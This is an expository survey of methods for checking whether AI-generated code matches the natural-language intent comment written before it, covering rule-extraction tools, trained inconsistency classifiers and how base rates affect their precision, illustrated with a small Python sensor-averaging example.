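# Checking AI-written code against natural language intent comments

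## What it means to check code against a comment

A comment is natural language text that a programmer puts in source code for other people to read, and the computer ignores it when running the program. Programmers have long used comments to record what a function (a named, reusable piece of code) takes in, what it returns and how to call it safely. With language models, a person can also write the comment first and have a model generate code meant to do what the comment describes. Here, an intent comment is a natural language statement, written before the code, of what the code should do.

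A person writes the intent comment, a language model writes the code, and a tool compares the two and reports whether they match. The tool may use hand-built rules, a trained classifier, another language model, tests or a formal proof.

Interest in such tools comes largely from the volume of code that AI now writes. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, note that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all report that AI writes 75% or more of their new code, and they quote Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher who barely looks at raw code any more. A two-sentence comment takes less time to read than the function beneath it. If a tool could reliably establish that the function does what the comment describes, people could supervise the work by reading and writing comments. *AfterVibe* (2026) goes further and proposes that specifications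 (statements of what a program must do) should replace code as the main thing that people write and review.

Scalable oversight means methods that let people supervise AI work too large or too hard for them to check directly. Bodkin and colleagues cite two standard definitions, one from 2016 that emphasizes the limited supply of human attention and one from 2022 that emphasizes systems that may outperform their supervisors. Comment checking mainly addresses the shortage of attention, since a competent programmer could understand most of the functions in question given the time.

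### A running example

Suppose someone who works with sensor data writes the comment in the function below, and a model writes the three lines of Python under it. The helper `is_valid` already exists in the project.

```python
def average_last(readings, n):
    """Return the average of the last n readings, ignoring
    invalid ones. Raise ValueError if n is less than 1."""
    recent = readings[-n:]
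    valid = [r for r in recent if is_valid(r)]
    return sum(valid) / len(valid)
```

The expression `readings[-n:]` takes the last n items of the list. The next line drops the invalid ones, and the last line averages what remains. If n is 3 and the readings are 10, 99, 30 and 50, where 99 is invalid, the code picks out 99, 30 and 50, drops the 99 and returns 40. But the English comment could also mean the last three *valid* readings, which are 10, 30 and 50 and average 30.

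The code does not implement the comment's second sentence, because it never raises the error. Python treats `readings[-0:]` as the whole list, so with n = 0 the function averages every valid reading and returns 30 (by coincidence, the number the person wanted for n = 3). The result looks plausible, and the program keeps running.

The comment also omits the case where none of the last n readings is valid. The code then divides by zero, and Python stops with a ZeroDivisionError. The person might accept that, but they might equally have wanted a zero, an empty value or a clearer error. The example therefore contains one missing behaviour, one ambiguity and one omission, and the methods in later sections handle some of these better than others.

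### Two gaps

The intent gap is the difference between what the person wants and what the comment says. A code-comment inconsistency is a case where the code's behaviour contradicts the comment or fails to deliver what it says. A tool that receives only the comment and the code can look for inconsistencies, but it can't check for an intent gap because it isn't given what the person wants.

*Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) uses "intent gap" more broadly, for the whole difference between what a user means and what a program does. The narrower use here separates the part of that difference that comparing code with a comment can detect from the part it can't. In Lahiri's example, someone asks a model to remove duplicates from a list of integers. Given the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, one programmer would return 1, 2, 3, 4, keeping one copy of the 2, and another would return 1, 3, 4, removing every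 number that repeats. Both programs match the request, so a checker would be right to approve either, but the user may still have the wrong one.

Such cases are common enough to matter. In *Guiding Human Validation of LLM-Generated Code via Verifiable Literate Programming*, Yuan, Lu and colleagues (2026) collected about 200 bugs from each of two language models on a set of demanding Python tasks. Of the bugs that a person could recognise from a plain-language account of the code, more than two fifths arose because the prompt left something open, which was the largest source. The models had made reasonable choices that nobody had confirmed. For example, some code filtered out records that the user expected to keep, much as the sensor code assumes one meaning of "the last n readings". Yuan and colleagues also observe that a formal proof can show that code has some property, but not that the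 property is what the user wanted; the same is true of weaker checks.

As a partial workaround, *Bootstrapping Coding Agents* (2026) recommends giving a specification to two engineers, or two independent models, and comparing the behaviour of the programs they write. If the programs behave differently, the specification is ambiguous. Two models given the sensor comment might well write programs that return 40 and 30. But the test only compares the programs with each other, so it misses the ambiguity if both models make the same guess.

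### Which side counts as right

For most of its history, research on code-comment inconsistency dealt with a different situation. A programmer changed a function, forgot the comment above it, and the comment went stale. Panthaplackel, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Just-In-Time Inconsistency Detection Between Comments and Source Code*, trace most inconsistencies to this cause. Zhong, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *CCISOLVER*, build it into a formal definition. They start with a method M and its comment C, and suppose that someone changes M into M′. An inconsistency exists when

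f(M′) ≠ g(C),

where f(M′) is what the changed code does and g(C) is what the original comment means. To repair the inconsistency is, by their definition, to write a new comment C′ such that f(M′) = g(C′). The code stays put and the comment moves.

Recent work still relies on this presumption. In *Natural Language-Focused Software Engineering via Code-Documentation Equivalence* (2026), a model rebuilds a function from its docstring (the comment at the head of a Python function). The method compares the result with the developer's version, and if the two differ, the model rewrites the docstring. In *CASCADE*, Kiecker, Sparka and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of real Java inconsistencies from commits in which developers had corrected inaccurate documentation, so the documentation is at fault in every inconsistent case.

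An early exception is *iComment: Bugs or Bad Comments?* by Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2007). Their tool found 60 mismatches in four large programs, and they judged 33 to be bugs and 27 to be bad comments. Two of the cases are almost the same in form. In the Linux kernel, a comment required callers of a function to hold a lock, one caller did not, and the developers confirmed a bug in the code. In Mozilla, a comment also required callers to hold a lock and the code released it before the call, but the developers replied that they should have deleted the comment. In neither case can a reader tell from the code and comment alone which is wrong. *DocPrism* (Xu, Wahab and colleagues, 2026) argues more generally that one cannot tell whether the code or the documentation is wrong without detailed knowledge of the project, and that automatically rewriting the documentation assumes the code is right.

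An intent comment supplies some of the missing knowledge because we know that it was written first, by the person whose wishes count, and that the code is an attempt to satisfy it. In the notation of Zhong and colleagues, C now stays fixed and the model has to produce an M for which f(M) = g(C). A mismatch is therefore treated as an error in the code. *The Obsolescence of High-Level Code* (2026) describes the same change for whole systems, where generated code is correct if it satisfies the specification that people maintain. The equation assumes that g(C) has a single meaning, but the sensor comment can be read in more than one way, so a tool has to pick an interpretation before it can compare the comment with the code.

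The presumption that the comment is correct can also be wrong in particular cases, because people miswrite requirements. Farrag (2026), in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, found a task in a widely used set of programming problems that asks for the smallest number whose factorial is divisible by the input. Its worked example gives 4 for an input of 5, but 4! is 24, which is not divisible by 5. A checker that tested code against that example would reject a correct program.

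The reversal also affects how far older results carry over to intent comments. A stale comment was usually true of some earlier version of the code, and it tends to be wrong just where someone edited that code. Code that a model writes from scratch has no earlier version, so it can go wrong anywhere, including by leaving out a requirement. High accuracy on stale comments is therefore indirect evidence about intent comments, but it is still evidence, because comparing code with a comment does not depend on which of the two is wrong. When Kiecker and colleagues ran their tool on live projects, several of the inconsistencies it found were faults in the code, including a random number function that crashed for part of the range its documentation covered.

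### Kinds of mismatch

Xu and colleagues sort inconsistencies into three kinds, and their terms suit intent comments well. One kind, the over-promise, is behaviour that the comment states but the code does not implement. Their example is a function in pandas, a Python library for data analysis. According to its documentation, the function stores a "True" for each successful use of a certain component, but the code only sets a mode and clears a list. The missing ValueError in the sensor code is also an over-promise.

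In a direct mismatch, the comment and the code logically conflict. For example, a function in Hoppscotch, a TypeScript project, is documented as returning the highest order index plus 1, but the code returns the index without adding anything. The sensor code would contain a direct mismatch if it took the *first* n readings. Direct mismatches are not always clearly distinct from over-promises. The missing error could also be described as a conflict, because for n = 0 the code returns a number where the comment specifies an exception, but this conflict comes from missing code rather than from a particular line.

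Conversely, an under-promise occurs when the code does something that the comment does not mention. Xu and colleagues cite a C++ function that moves to the start of a list before it fetches an item, a detail that callers don't need to know. They designed their tool to discard under-promises, reasoning that documentation is naturally briefer than code and that reporting every difference would make the real errors hard to find.

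That reasoning is sound for documentation that people wrote to describe finished code. It applies less well when a model wrote the code, because an undocumented behaviour may be a decision the model made on the person's behalf. The ZeroDivisionError in the sensor code is an under-promise by this definition, and the person may well care about it. Someone whose model-written export function also deleted the original file would care too. Yet most under-promises in AI-written code will be as harmless as the C++ one, and a tool that reports them all gives the person nearly as much to read as the code itself.

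### Before and after an edit

Checks also differ in the information they receive. Panthaplackel and colleagues introduced the distinction between post hoc checks, which use only the current comment and code, and just-in-time checks, which run when someone edits the code and also use the earlier version. In one of their examples, an edit changed the return type of a method called `nodeIds()` from an array to a set, but the comment still described an array. A check that has both versions of the code can use the change of type to find the word in the comment that is now wrong.

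Whether a check is just-in-time or post hoc depends on whether it has an earlier version of the code to compare against, not on how soon it runs. When a model writes a function from a new intent comment, there is no earlier version, so even a check that runs within a second of generation is post hoc. Just-in-time checks become possible once a model revises code that already has its comment. For example, the sensor function might once have contained a line raising ValueError for n below 1, which a model deleted while tidying up. A just-in-time check would have both the deleted line and the comment that still requires it, while a post hoc check would have to detect the omission from the current code and comment alone.

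### Measuring a check

A check that flags suspicious functions can make two kinds of error: a false rejection, where it judges that correct code does not match its comment or requirement, and a false acceptance, where it judges that faulty code does. These terms are clearer than the more common "false positive" and "false negative", which swap meanings between papers. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (Jin and Chen, 2026) treats "correct" as the positive verdict, so a false rejection is a false negative, while Xu and colleagues treat "inconsistent" as the positive verdict, which makes a false rejection a false positive.

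Precision is the share of flagged cases that are real inconsistencies. Recall is the share of real inconsistencies that the check flags. Precision is easier to measure because it only requires examining the flagged cases, whereas recall requires knowing which inconsistencies the check missed. Xu and colleagues needed 5 to 15 minutes to judge each flagged function, and they measured only precision for their main collection of 1,991 functions. They counted a function as a success if the tool reported at least one of its real inconsistencies, so a tool that caught the missing ValueError in the sensor code would get full credit for that function even if it missed everything else.

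Precision depends on more than the quality of the check. It also depends on the base rate, the share of all checked code that is in fact inconsistent. Let b be the base rate, r the recall and s the share of consistent code that the check leaves unflagged. Out of N functions, bN are inconsistent and the check flags r·bN of them. The other (1 − b)N are consistent, and it wrongly flags a share 1 − s of those. Dividing the real finds by all the flags gives

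precision = b·r / (b·r + (1 − b)·(1 − s)).

The false rejection rate is 1 − s and the false acceptance rate is 1 − r. Take an imaginary check with r = 0.90 and s = 0.95 and run it on 1,000 functions:

| Base rate | Real inconsistencies flagged | Consistent functions flagged | Precision | Inconsistencies missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 450 | 25 | 95% | 50 |
| 10% | 90 | 45 | 67% | 10 |
| 1% | 9 | about 50 | 15% | 1 |

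Every row uses the same check. At a base rate of 1%, precision is 15%, so more than five in six flags are false alarms. Perfect recall would raise precision only to 17%, while halving the false rejection rate would raise it to 27%.

Researchers often test on sets in which half the cases are inconsistent, as Panthaplackel and colleagues did. This overstates precision if inconsistencies are rarer in practice. When Kiecker and colleagues raised the share of consistent code in their test set from 50% to 90%, the precision of all four approaches they tested fell. Farrag calculated the effect for language model reviewers that must explain each rejection and propose a fix. About 12% of their rejections concern correct code if 30% of programs are faulty, rising to about 35% if only 10% are faulty.

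Nobody knows the base rate for AI-written code in general, and it varies with the model and the task. For ordinary open-source code, Xu and colleagues confirmed over-promises or direct mismatches in 11% of the functions they sampled, which they regard as a lower bound. The base rate should fall as models get better at following comments. The formula implies that a larger share of the alarms from a check of constant quality would then be false, so people would have less reason to look into each one.

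All these figures depend on someone's judgement of which code is correct. Farrag found defects in 79 programs that had passed an audit as correct, so some rejections that seemed false were right. For the sensor function, the judgement depends on what "the last n readings" means. If the people who label the test cases accept 40 as the right answer, a check that also accepts it counts as a success, even if the person wanted 30.

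## Extracting fixed kinds of rules from comments

The oldest way to check code against a comment is to look for one kind of statement, chosen in advance, such as "the caller must hold this lock". This way, the tool doesn't need to understand English in general. It fills in a template with the names from each matching sentence and skips the rest of the comment. It then checks the code against the completed template, either by examining the code without running it (static analysis) or by running it on generated inputs.

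### From a sentence to a rule

iComment, the 2007 tool for C and C++, has twelve templates, six positive and six negative. In one of them, a program must claim a resource R, such as a lock, before entering a function F. In another, function A must run before function B.

A comment can contain the word "lock" without stating a rule about locking. For example, "returns -EBUSY if a lock is held" only describes a return value. A comment can also contain "not" and still state a positive rule, such as that callers must hold a lock so that a conflict will not occur. Tan and colleagues therefore kept only comments that contain "lock" and one of the ten words most closely associated with it, such as "hold" or "acquire". Language-processing software labelled the parts of speech and found the subject and object of each verb. A decision tree, a simple classifier that sorts items through a series of tests,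 then selected the template. Its tests included whether the comment was inside or outside a function and whether it contained a word like "must". Labelling 543 comments by hand for this classifier took the researchers a little over two hours.

iComment extracted 1,832 rules from 4,220 candidate comments in four programs. Its checker followed the possible paths through each program and tracked whether the required lock or call had occurred. A Linux programmer had written "surely we need some locking for traversing the list?" beside a loop. iComment turned this question into a rule that the function must claim a lock, and found that the function never did. The Linux developers confirmed the bug and fixed it.

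iComment flagged 98 mismatches in total, of which 60 were real, a precision of 61%. Developers had confirmed 19 of the 60 by publication. Precision was lower than the tool's accuracy in classifying test comments, which was over 90%, partly because real inconsistencies were rare, with only about 3 found for every 100 rules.

iComment also had to guess which side was wrong. It counted the places where the code obeyed a rule and the places where the code broke it. If about 80% or more obeyed, it treated the exceptions as bugs, and if most broke the rule, it blamed the comment. This majority vote would be a poor guide for intent comments. A model that misunderstands an instruction may violate it everywhere, and iComment would then conclude that the person's instruction was the mistake.

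### Checking a rule by running the code

*@tComment* (Tan, Marinov and colleagues, 2012) applied the method to Java, and only to whether a caller may pass null, Java's marker for a missing object, as a given parameter. Extraction is easy because Java has a standard comment format, Javadoc, in which a @param tag describes a parameter and a @throws tag describes an exception (an error that the code raises). If a word such as "not" or "never" appears within three words of "null" in a @param tag, @tComment infers that passing null should cause an exception. If "null" appears without a negation, it infers that the method should run normally. It can also infer which exception to expect from a @throws tag.

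@tComment checks these rules with a modified version of Randoop, a program that generates random sequences of method calls. In JodaTime, a date library, one comment described a parameter as "not null", but the method threw no exception when a generated test passed null. The JodaTime developers corrected the comment. However, "not null" may mean that the method must reject null, or it may only warn callers that anything could happen if they pass it. @tComment assumes the first meaning, which suits libraries that can't trust their callers.

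Across seven projects, 2,713 tags contained "null", and @tComment inferred 2,479 rules from them. In hand-checked samples, it interpreted 97–100% of tags correctly. But the random tests exercised only 433 of the rules. The tests produced 68 flags, of which 29 were real (43% precision). Developers had fixed 5 of these by the time of the paper, and slides for *@tComment* (2012) report 12 fixed.

The overall precision hides a large difference between two kinds of flag. In 30 cases, the comment specified an exception and the method raised none, and 22 of these flags (73%) were real. In another 34 cases, the method raised an exception although the comment allowed null, and only 4 of these flags (12%) were real. An unexpected exception can have many causes, such as an earlier call in the random sequence creating a bad object. A missing exception is easier to interpret, and the missing ValueError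 in the sensor function is of this more reliable kind.

*Translating Code Comments to Procedure Specifications* (Blasi, Goffi and colleagues, 2018) presents Jdoctor, which extended the approach from null to conditions in general. Jdoctor translates @param, @return and @throws tags into executable Java expressions. The paper's poster has an example from a program that handles graphs (networks of linked points). According to its comment, a method that lists a point's neighbours must not receive null, returns a list that is not empty, and throws a particular exception if the point is not in the graph. To use the last condition, Jdoctor has to match the English phrase to code that tests whether the graph contains the point.

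Jdoctor achieved 92% precision and 83% recall in an evaluation covering 829 translations from six projects. These figures measure whether it translated the comments correctly, so they aren't comparable with the 61% and 43% above, which measure whether flagged mismatches were real. Randoop produced fewer false alarms and revealed more defects when Blasi and colleagues gave it the translated conditions.

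### Language models as translators

These three tools are now obsolete. Their keyword lists and hand-trained classifiers could handle only a limited range of phrasing. Language models handle varied phrasing much better, so recent hybrid tools use one to extract the rule from the comment and still use program analysis to check the code against it.

*Detecting Multi-Parameter Constraint Inconsistencies in Python Data Science Libraries* (Xu, Xie and colleagues, 2024; a different Xu from the *DocPrism* paper) presents one such hybrid, now called MPChecker. It checks constraints that involve several parameters at once. For example, the documentation of statsmodels, a statistics library, described a warning that appears if one setting is not "n" *and* another is not False, but in the code either condition was enough to trigger it.

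MPChecker uses GPT-4 to write the documented constraint as a logical formula. It then applies symbolic execution, which analyses a function with symbols in place of actual inputs and records the conditions that lead down each path through the code. A solver (software that checks whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once) tests the documented constraint against each path's conditions. If a path ends in an error, MPChecker reverses the result, since the constraint should rule that path out.

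GPT-4 extracted 66 of 72 constraints correctly. To allow for its slips, MPChecker also scores how similar each documented constraint is to the nearest conditions in the code. In the published version, Xu, Xie and colleagues (2025) discard a mismatch if the similarity is above 0.85, because such a near miss probably comes from GPT-4 misreading the text. But real errors can be near misses too. The score for a simple condition is a weighted average over its parameter, operator and value, with weight β on the operator. Suppose the documentation says x < 1 and the code tests x <= 1. The parameter and value match exactly and the two operators have a similarity of 0.82, so

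similarity = (1 − β) + 0.82β = 1 − 0.18β.

This is above 0.85 unless the weight β is greater than about 0.83, so with a smaller β, MPChecker would discard a real off-by-one error as a misreading.

For their main test, Xu and colleagues altered real constraints to create 126 inconsistent cases and 90 consistent ones. MPChecker flagged 119 cases, of which 117 were actual inconsistencies, a precision of 98%. The paper reports "92.8% precision", but that is 117 out of 126, or recall as defined here. GPT-4 alone found only 7 of the 126 when given the same documentation and code, though current models are far stronger.

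More than half of these test cases were inconsistent, and MPChecker wrongly flagged 2 of the 90 consistent ones, or 2.2%. If its error rates stayed the same, its precision would be about 82% if 10% of cases were inconsistent and about 30% if 1% were. These estimates are rough because they rest on only two false positives. The researchers also reported 14 inconsistencies in real libraries to the developers, who confirmed 11. In two of the other three cases, the code that enforced the constraint was in another file. In the third, the researchers had interpreted an ambiguous English sentence differently from the developers.

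Zhang, Liu and colleagues, in *Leveraging Large Language Model to Assist Detecting Rust Code Comment Inconsistency*, divide the work in the same way for Rust. Their tool, RustC4, extracts constraints on the range of an integer, whether a collection may be empty, and which positions in a collection are valid. It compares these with constraints that static analysis derives from the code. In the *DocPrism* paper, Xu and colleagues put the precision of both RustC4 and MPChecker above 0.95, and attribute it to each tool being restricted to particular patterns in a single language.

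Narrow patterns can't fully explain the improvement, since iComment and @tComment were just as narrow and reached only 61% and 43%. Better extraction probably explains some of it. The tests also differed, at least for MPChecker, whose figure comes from documentation altered to contain many errors, while the older tools had to find rare errors in real projects.

*SmartCoCo* checks smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain and often control money, by matching constraints from their comments with facts about the code. It reported 4,732 inconsistencies in 101,780 contracts, with a precision of just over 79% on a labelled sample. A later tool, SmartComment, presented in *Detecting Code-Comment Inconsistencies in Smart Contracts by Combining LLM and Program Analysis* (2026), has no fixed list of rule types. Program analysis first supplies the relevant code, and a language model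 then imitates a discussion between a code reviewer and a developer to identify possible mismatches. To confirm each mismatch, program analysis generates variants of the program and compares them.

SmartComment found 203 real inconsistencies in 1,000 contracts, with a precision of 79.9%. SmartCoCo found about 37 per 1,000 contracts, if its precision held for all its reports. That would mean SmartComment found more than five times as many at almost the same precision, though the ratio is rough because the two sets of contracts may differ in how many comments they contain. The comparison suggests that a tool can cover more kinds of statement without raising more false alarms per real inconsistency. Much of SmartComment's performance comes from program analysis, which raised its F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) from 58.7% to 81.3%.

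### What the patterns leave out

The second sentence of the sensor comment, "Raise ValueError if n is less than 1", is well suited to a rule checker. The older tools would not catch the fault as built, because iComment's templates have no place for conditions, @tComment looks only for null, and Jdoctor works on Java. MPChecker does work on Python, but this rule involves only one parameter. A Python tool with Jdoctor's design, however, could translate the sentence into

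n < 1 → the function raises ValueError

and then run the function with a few small values of n. With the readings from the example, the code raises no error when n is 0 or −1, so the tool would flag it. Static analysis could reach the same conclusion without running anything, since the function contains no test of n and no instruction to raise an error.

The first sentence specifies the average of the last n readings, "ignoring invalid ones". It contains no condition on a parameter and names no exception, so a tool of this kind extracts nothing from it. The tool therefore can't determine whether 40 or 30 is the right answer, and it would also accept a function that averaged the *first* n readings or returned their sum. It might even misinterpret "ignoring", which here means leaving some items out of a list, because "ignored" in MPChecker's vocabulary means that the code doesn't use a parameter.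 Once the model added the missing ValueError, the tool would report no inconsistencies, and a person could easily mistake this for approval of the whole function.

A tool with high recall within its pattern can therefore have very low recall overall. If a share c of all inconsistencies fall within the pattern and the tool catches a share r of those, its overall recall is c·r. MPChecker's r was 0.93 in its main test. If 10% of the inconsistencies in some body of code involved constraints across several parameters, MPChecker would, at that rate, find about 9% of all the inconsistencies.

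No study seems to have measured c for ordinary code, or even counted how many comments in a random sample state a rule that such tools can check. The available figures are indirect. In the seven Java projects studied in @tComment, 24.2% of Javadoc comments contain the word "null", but these projects were well-documented libraries, and a comment that mentions null usually makes other statements too. For example, Kiecker and colleagues cite a Java comment that describes a text comparison as "case insensitive, or both null". The error was in "case insensitive", which a null checker would ignore.

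Other patterns are rarer. iComment analysed four programs containing about 1.8 million lines of comments. Even if each of its 4,220 candidates were four lines long, they would make up less than 1% of those lines. To collect 72 constraints for MPChecker, the researchers read through roughly 6,000 documentation changes that remained after an automatic filter had removed most of the irrelevant ones.

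Builders can add more patterns, but for every new topic, iComment needed new labelled examples, new templates and an extension to its checker. The common topics also vary from program to program. Comments in the Linux kernel often concern interrupts, for example, while Mozilla's more often concern errors and return values. A language model removes most of the labelling, but someone still has to define what the program analysis should check.

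Whoever writes an intent comment can also help by stating requirements as explicit conditions and exceptions. "Raise ValueError if n is less than 1" already has this form. A function's main job, here computing the right average, is harder to state this way.

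## Training classifiers to spot mismatches

Unlike a rule checker, a trained classifier needs no templates. Researchers train a neural network on thousands of comment-code pairs, each labelled consistent or inconsistent, and the network learns to predict the labels of new pairs. In principle it can then check any comment against its code, but its accuracy is limited by the quality of its labels, and labelling by hand is slow. At the 5 to 15 minutes per function that Xu and colleagues needed for *DocPrism*, one person would take roughly two to six years to label 40,000 pairs.

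### Labels from commit history

Panthaplackel and colleagues found a way to get labels for free. Their dataset, which later papers call JITDATA, has 40,688 examples from 1,518 open-source Java projects, and the labels come from the projects' own histories. The researchers looked for commits (saved sets of changes) in which a developer had modified a method, as Java programmers call a function. Let C₁ and M₁ be the comment and the method before the commit, and C₂ and M₂ the same two afterwards. Each example pairs the old comment C₁ with the new code M₂, and the label follows from what the developer did to the comment:

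- if C₁ ≠ C₂, the pair counts as inconsistent;
- if C₁ = C₂, the pair counts as consistent.

The researchers reasoned that a developer who rewrites a comment while changing the code probably does so because the old comment would now be wrong, and that one who leaves it alone probably thinks it still holds. Each example covers one part of a Javadoc comment: a @return tag, a @param tag or the opening summary sentence. Most code changes left the comment alone, so the researchers discarded consistent examples until half of those remaining were inconsistent.

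Developers also edit comments for other reasons. In *Code Comment Inconsistency Detection and Rectification Using a Large Language Model*, Rong, Yu and colleagues show a sample training pair from JITDATA for a method that parses JSON. The old comment correctly described the two possible return types but misspelled "either" as "ether" and "JSONArray" as "JSONArry". The developer fixed the spelling in a commit that also changed the code. The pair counts as inconsistent because the comment's text changed, even though the comment was never wrong about the code.

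The opposite error is worse for this purpose. If a developer changes what a method does and forgets to update the comment, the classifier should learn to catch the stale comment. But because C₁ = C₂, the pair goes into the dataset as consistent. Panthaplackel and colleagues knew about both problems. They filtered out some unrelated comment edits, chose popular and well-maintained projects, and checked 300 test examples by hand. According to Xu and colleagues, that check found wrong labels on 26–28% of the inconsistent examples and 8–12% of the consistent ones.

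In a later audit, Zhong and colleagues had two experienced programmers examine 600 JITDATA pairs labelled inconsistent, 200 for each part of the comment. The programmers judged 274 of the pairs (45.67%) to be consistent. In 219 of these, the comment had only gained or lost detail. For example, one developer shortened "Removes the account with the primary key from the database" by dropping the words about the primary key, and both versions are true. In the other 55, the developer had corrected spelling, changed capitalisation or small words such as "a" and "the", or reworded the comment. Summary sentences had the most wrong labels, 111 out of 200.

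The two noise estimates, about 27% and about 46%, probably differ in part because people disagree about whether missing detail counts as a mismatch. Zhong and colleagues count only contradictions, so they exclude these omissions, or under-promises.

This much noise changes what a high score means. The usual score is F1:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

If the audit's error rate holds for the JITDATA test set and every "consistent" label is right, a perfect detector would flag only the 54% of "inconsistent" pairs that really are inconsistent. Measured against the labels, it would have 100% precision, 54% recall and an F1 of 70%. With the lower noise estimate, its F1 would be 84%. The best systems described below score higher, at about 90%, so they must have learned, at least in part, to predict whether a developer would edit a comment, and a typo is a good clue to that.

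To get cleaner data, Zhong and colleagues built CCIBench from JITDATA. They removed duplicates, wrote rules to filter out spelling fixes and similar edits, and had three language models vote on the remaining "inconsistent" pairs, keeping those that at least two models judged inconsistent. CCIBench has 22,360 examples, and half of the pairs in its test set are again labeled inconsistent. It is probably easier as well as cleaner, because the vote removes any real inconsistency that at least two models missed. The filters also target only wrong "inconsistent" labels, so a stale comment that the developer forgot to update can still be labeled consistent.

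### Five classifiers and their scores

Panthaplackel and colleagues trained neural networks that take in a comment and a method. One part of the network encodes the comment, and another encodes the code as a sequence of symbols, a syntax tree (a diagram of its grammatical structure) or both. An attention mechanism then estimates how strongly each word of the comment relates to each part of the code, and the network outputs a single verdict on whether the two match. In the just-in-time version, the network takes in the developer's edit instead of the plain code, with tags showing which symbols were kept, inserted, deleted or replaced.

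The post hoc versions had an F1 of 66–67% on the full test set. Flagging every pair would score about the same, because in a balanced set it gives a precision of 50%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 66.7%. Their accuracy was 59–65%, somewhat better than the 50% expected from guessing. The just-in-time versions reached an F1 of 77–78%, or 80–81% with some hand-designed clues, such as whether a word occurs in both the comment and the code. The gap was wider on the 300 hand-checked examples, where the post hoc versions scored 63–65% and the just-in-time versions scored 81–87%.

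Much of this advantage comes from very simple information. The researchers also tried an untrained rule that flags a comment if it shares a word with code that the edit deleted or replaced. It scored an F1 of 68%, slightly higher than all three of their post hoc networks.

The scores also depended on the part of the comment. With the extra clues, the just-in-time networks had an F1 of about 90% on @param tags, 80% on @return tags and 70% on summary sentences, which are the closest thing in JITDATA to an intent comment. Bad labels probably explain some of the difference, since the networks scored 86–90% on summaries in the hand-checked examples.

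*DocChecker* (Dau, Guo and Bui, 2023) builds on UniXcoder, a 124-million-parameter network that other researchers had already trained on code and text. It takes a source file in any of ten programming languages, splits it into functions, and checks whether each function's comment matches its code. It also generates a replacement for each comment it flags. On JITDATA, which covers only Java, its post hoc F1 was 74.3% and its accuracy was 72.3%.

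C4RLLaMA, by Rong and colleagues, is a fine-tuned version of CodeLLaMA, an open language model with 7 billion parameters. It takes a question ("Is the given code consistent with the corresponding summary?") followed by the code and the comment, and outputs a sentence with the verdict and, if they are inconsistent, a revised comment. The training method discourages the model from assigning complete certainty to any label, which limits the harm from wrong labels in the training data.

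C4RLLaMA had a post hoc F1 of 89.0%, far above DocChecker's, but its just-in-time F1 was lower, at 84.1%, even though the model had more information in that setting. Rong and colleagues suspected that the unusual tags JITDATA puts around edits had lowered the score. When they restored the ordinary format programmers use to show changes, the just-in-time F1 rose to 91.4%.

CCISolver, by Zhong and colleagues, works only in the just-in-time setting. Its detector takes the old comment, the new code and the tagged edit, and predicts whether the comment still matches the code. A separate language model then writes new comments only for the flagged cases, which makes the system about 36% faster than C4RLLaMA. The detector's F1 was 86.2% on JITDATA and 89.54% on CCIBench.

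Synthetic training data raised the F1 of CCISolver's detector on CCIBench from 86.6% to 89.54%. In each of ten rounds, the researchers took a tenth of the cases the detector got wrong and had GPT-4o write similar ones for it to train on. The detector still missed some plain contradictions. In one, a comment quoted the exact call a method made, and an edit changed what the method passed to that call. Most of the line stayed the same, and Zhong and colleagues think this similarity misled the detector.

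CARL-CCI, from *Larger Is Not Always Better* (Nguyen, Bui and Nguyen, 2025), is the most accurate of the five on these datasets. It is built on a small code model called CodeT5+ and also works only just-in-time. It takes the removed code, the added code, the comment and the tagged edit in sequence, and outputs the probability that the comment is now inconsistent. Its F1 was 90.9% on JITDATA and 93.4% on CCIBench, but fell to 87.8% and 90.2% without the separate lists and tags. With 110 million parameters, CARL-CCI beat fine-tuned models with around 7 billion, so the way it presents the edit seems to matter more than model size.

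| Classifier | Post hoc F1, JITDATA | Just-in-time F1, JITDATA | Just-in-time F1, CCIBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagging every pair | 66.7% | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| Original JITDATA networks | 66–67% | 77–81% | 81–88% |
| DocChecker | 74.3% | 72.2% | 76.2% |
| C4RLLaMA | 89.0% | 84.1% (91.4% with ordinary edit format) | 88.7% |
| CCISolver | none | 86.2% | 89.5% |
| CARL-CCI | none | 90.9% | 93.4% |

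The CCIBench figures for the first three systems and DocChecker's just-in-time figure on JITDATA come from reruns by Zhong and colleagues, who also gave C4RLLaMA a newer base model. Small differences between rows are therefore weak evidence that one system is better than another.

All of these tests use balanced data, but ordinary commits aren't balanced. CARL-CCI's precision on CCIBench was 94%. With the same error rates, its precision would fall to about 64% if one comment in ten were inconsistent, and to about 14% if one in a hundred were. These estimates also rest on the generous assumption that the classifier works as well on ordinary code as on its test set.

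### The same classifier on ordinary code

Xu and colleagues tested that assumption for C4RLLaMA. They took 500 documented Java functions from the current code of five popular projects. The test was post hoc because there were no edits to examine. They trained C4RLLaMA with its developers' scripts and came within about 3% of the published results on JITDATA, so a faulty set-up is unlikely.

C4RLLaMA flagged all 500 functions. Each JITDATA example contains only one part of the documentation, so Xu and colleagues also split the comments into 1,159 summaries and tags. C4RLLaMA flagged 1,158 of them.

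They then labelled the results for a random sample of 50 functions. They counted a flag as correct if C4RLLaMA's revision changed a passage that really was inconsistent, even if the new wording was also wrong. By this fairly lenient standard, precision was 0.08, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.05 to 0.14. Precision on a sample from JITDATA was 0.83 by the same standard, so the way of measuring can't explain the fall. DocPrism had a precision of 0.58 on the same 500 functions, so higher precision was possible on this data.

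A precision of 0.08 is what one would expect from a check that gives no information. When a check flags everything, r = 1 and s = 0, and the formula for precision reduces to

precision = b.

The precision then equals the base rate, so checking functions at random would turn up inconsistencies about as often as checking the ones C4RLLaMA flags.

Xu and colleagues attribute the collapse to distribution shift, meaning that the data in use differ from the training data. In JITDATA, the comment and code in an inconsistent pair never appeared together in any version of a project. The developer replaced C₁ in the same commit that introduced M₂, and the dataset's creators paired the two afterwards. The inconsistencies in real code are the ones developers didn't notice. JITDATA contains these only by mistake, labelled "consistent", so a network that learns from it is never trained on a correctly labelled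 example.

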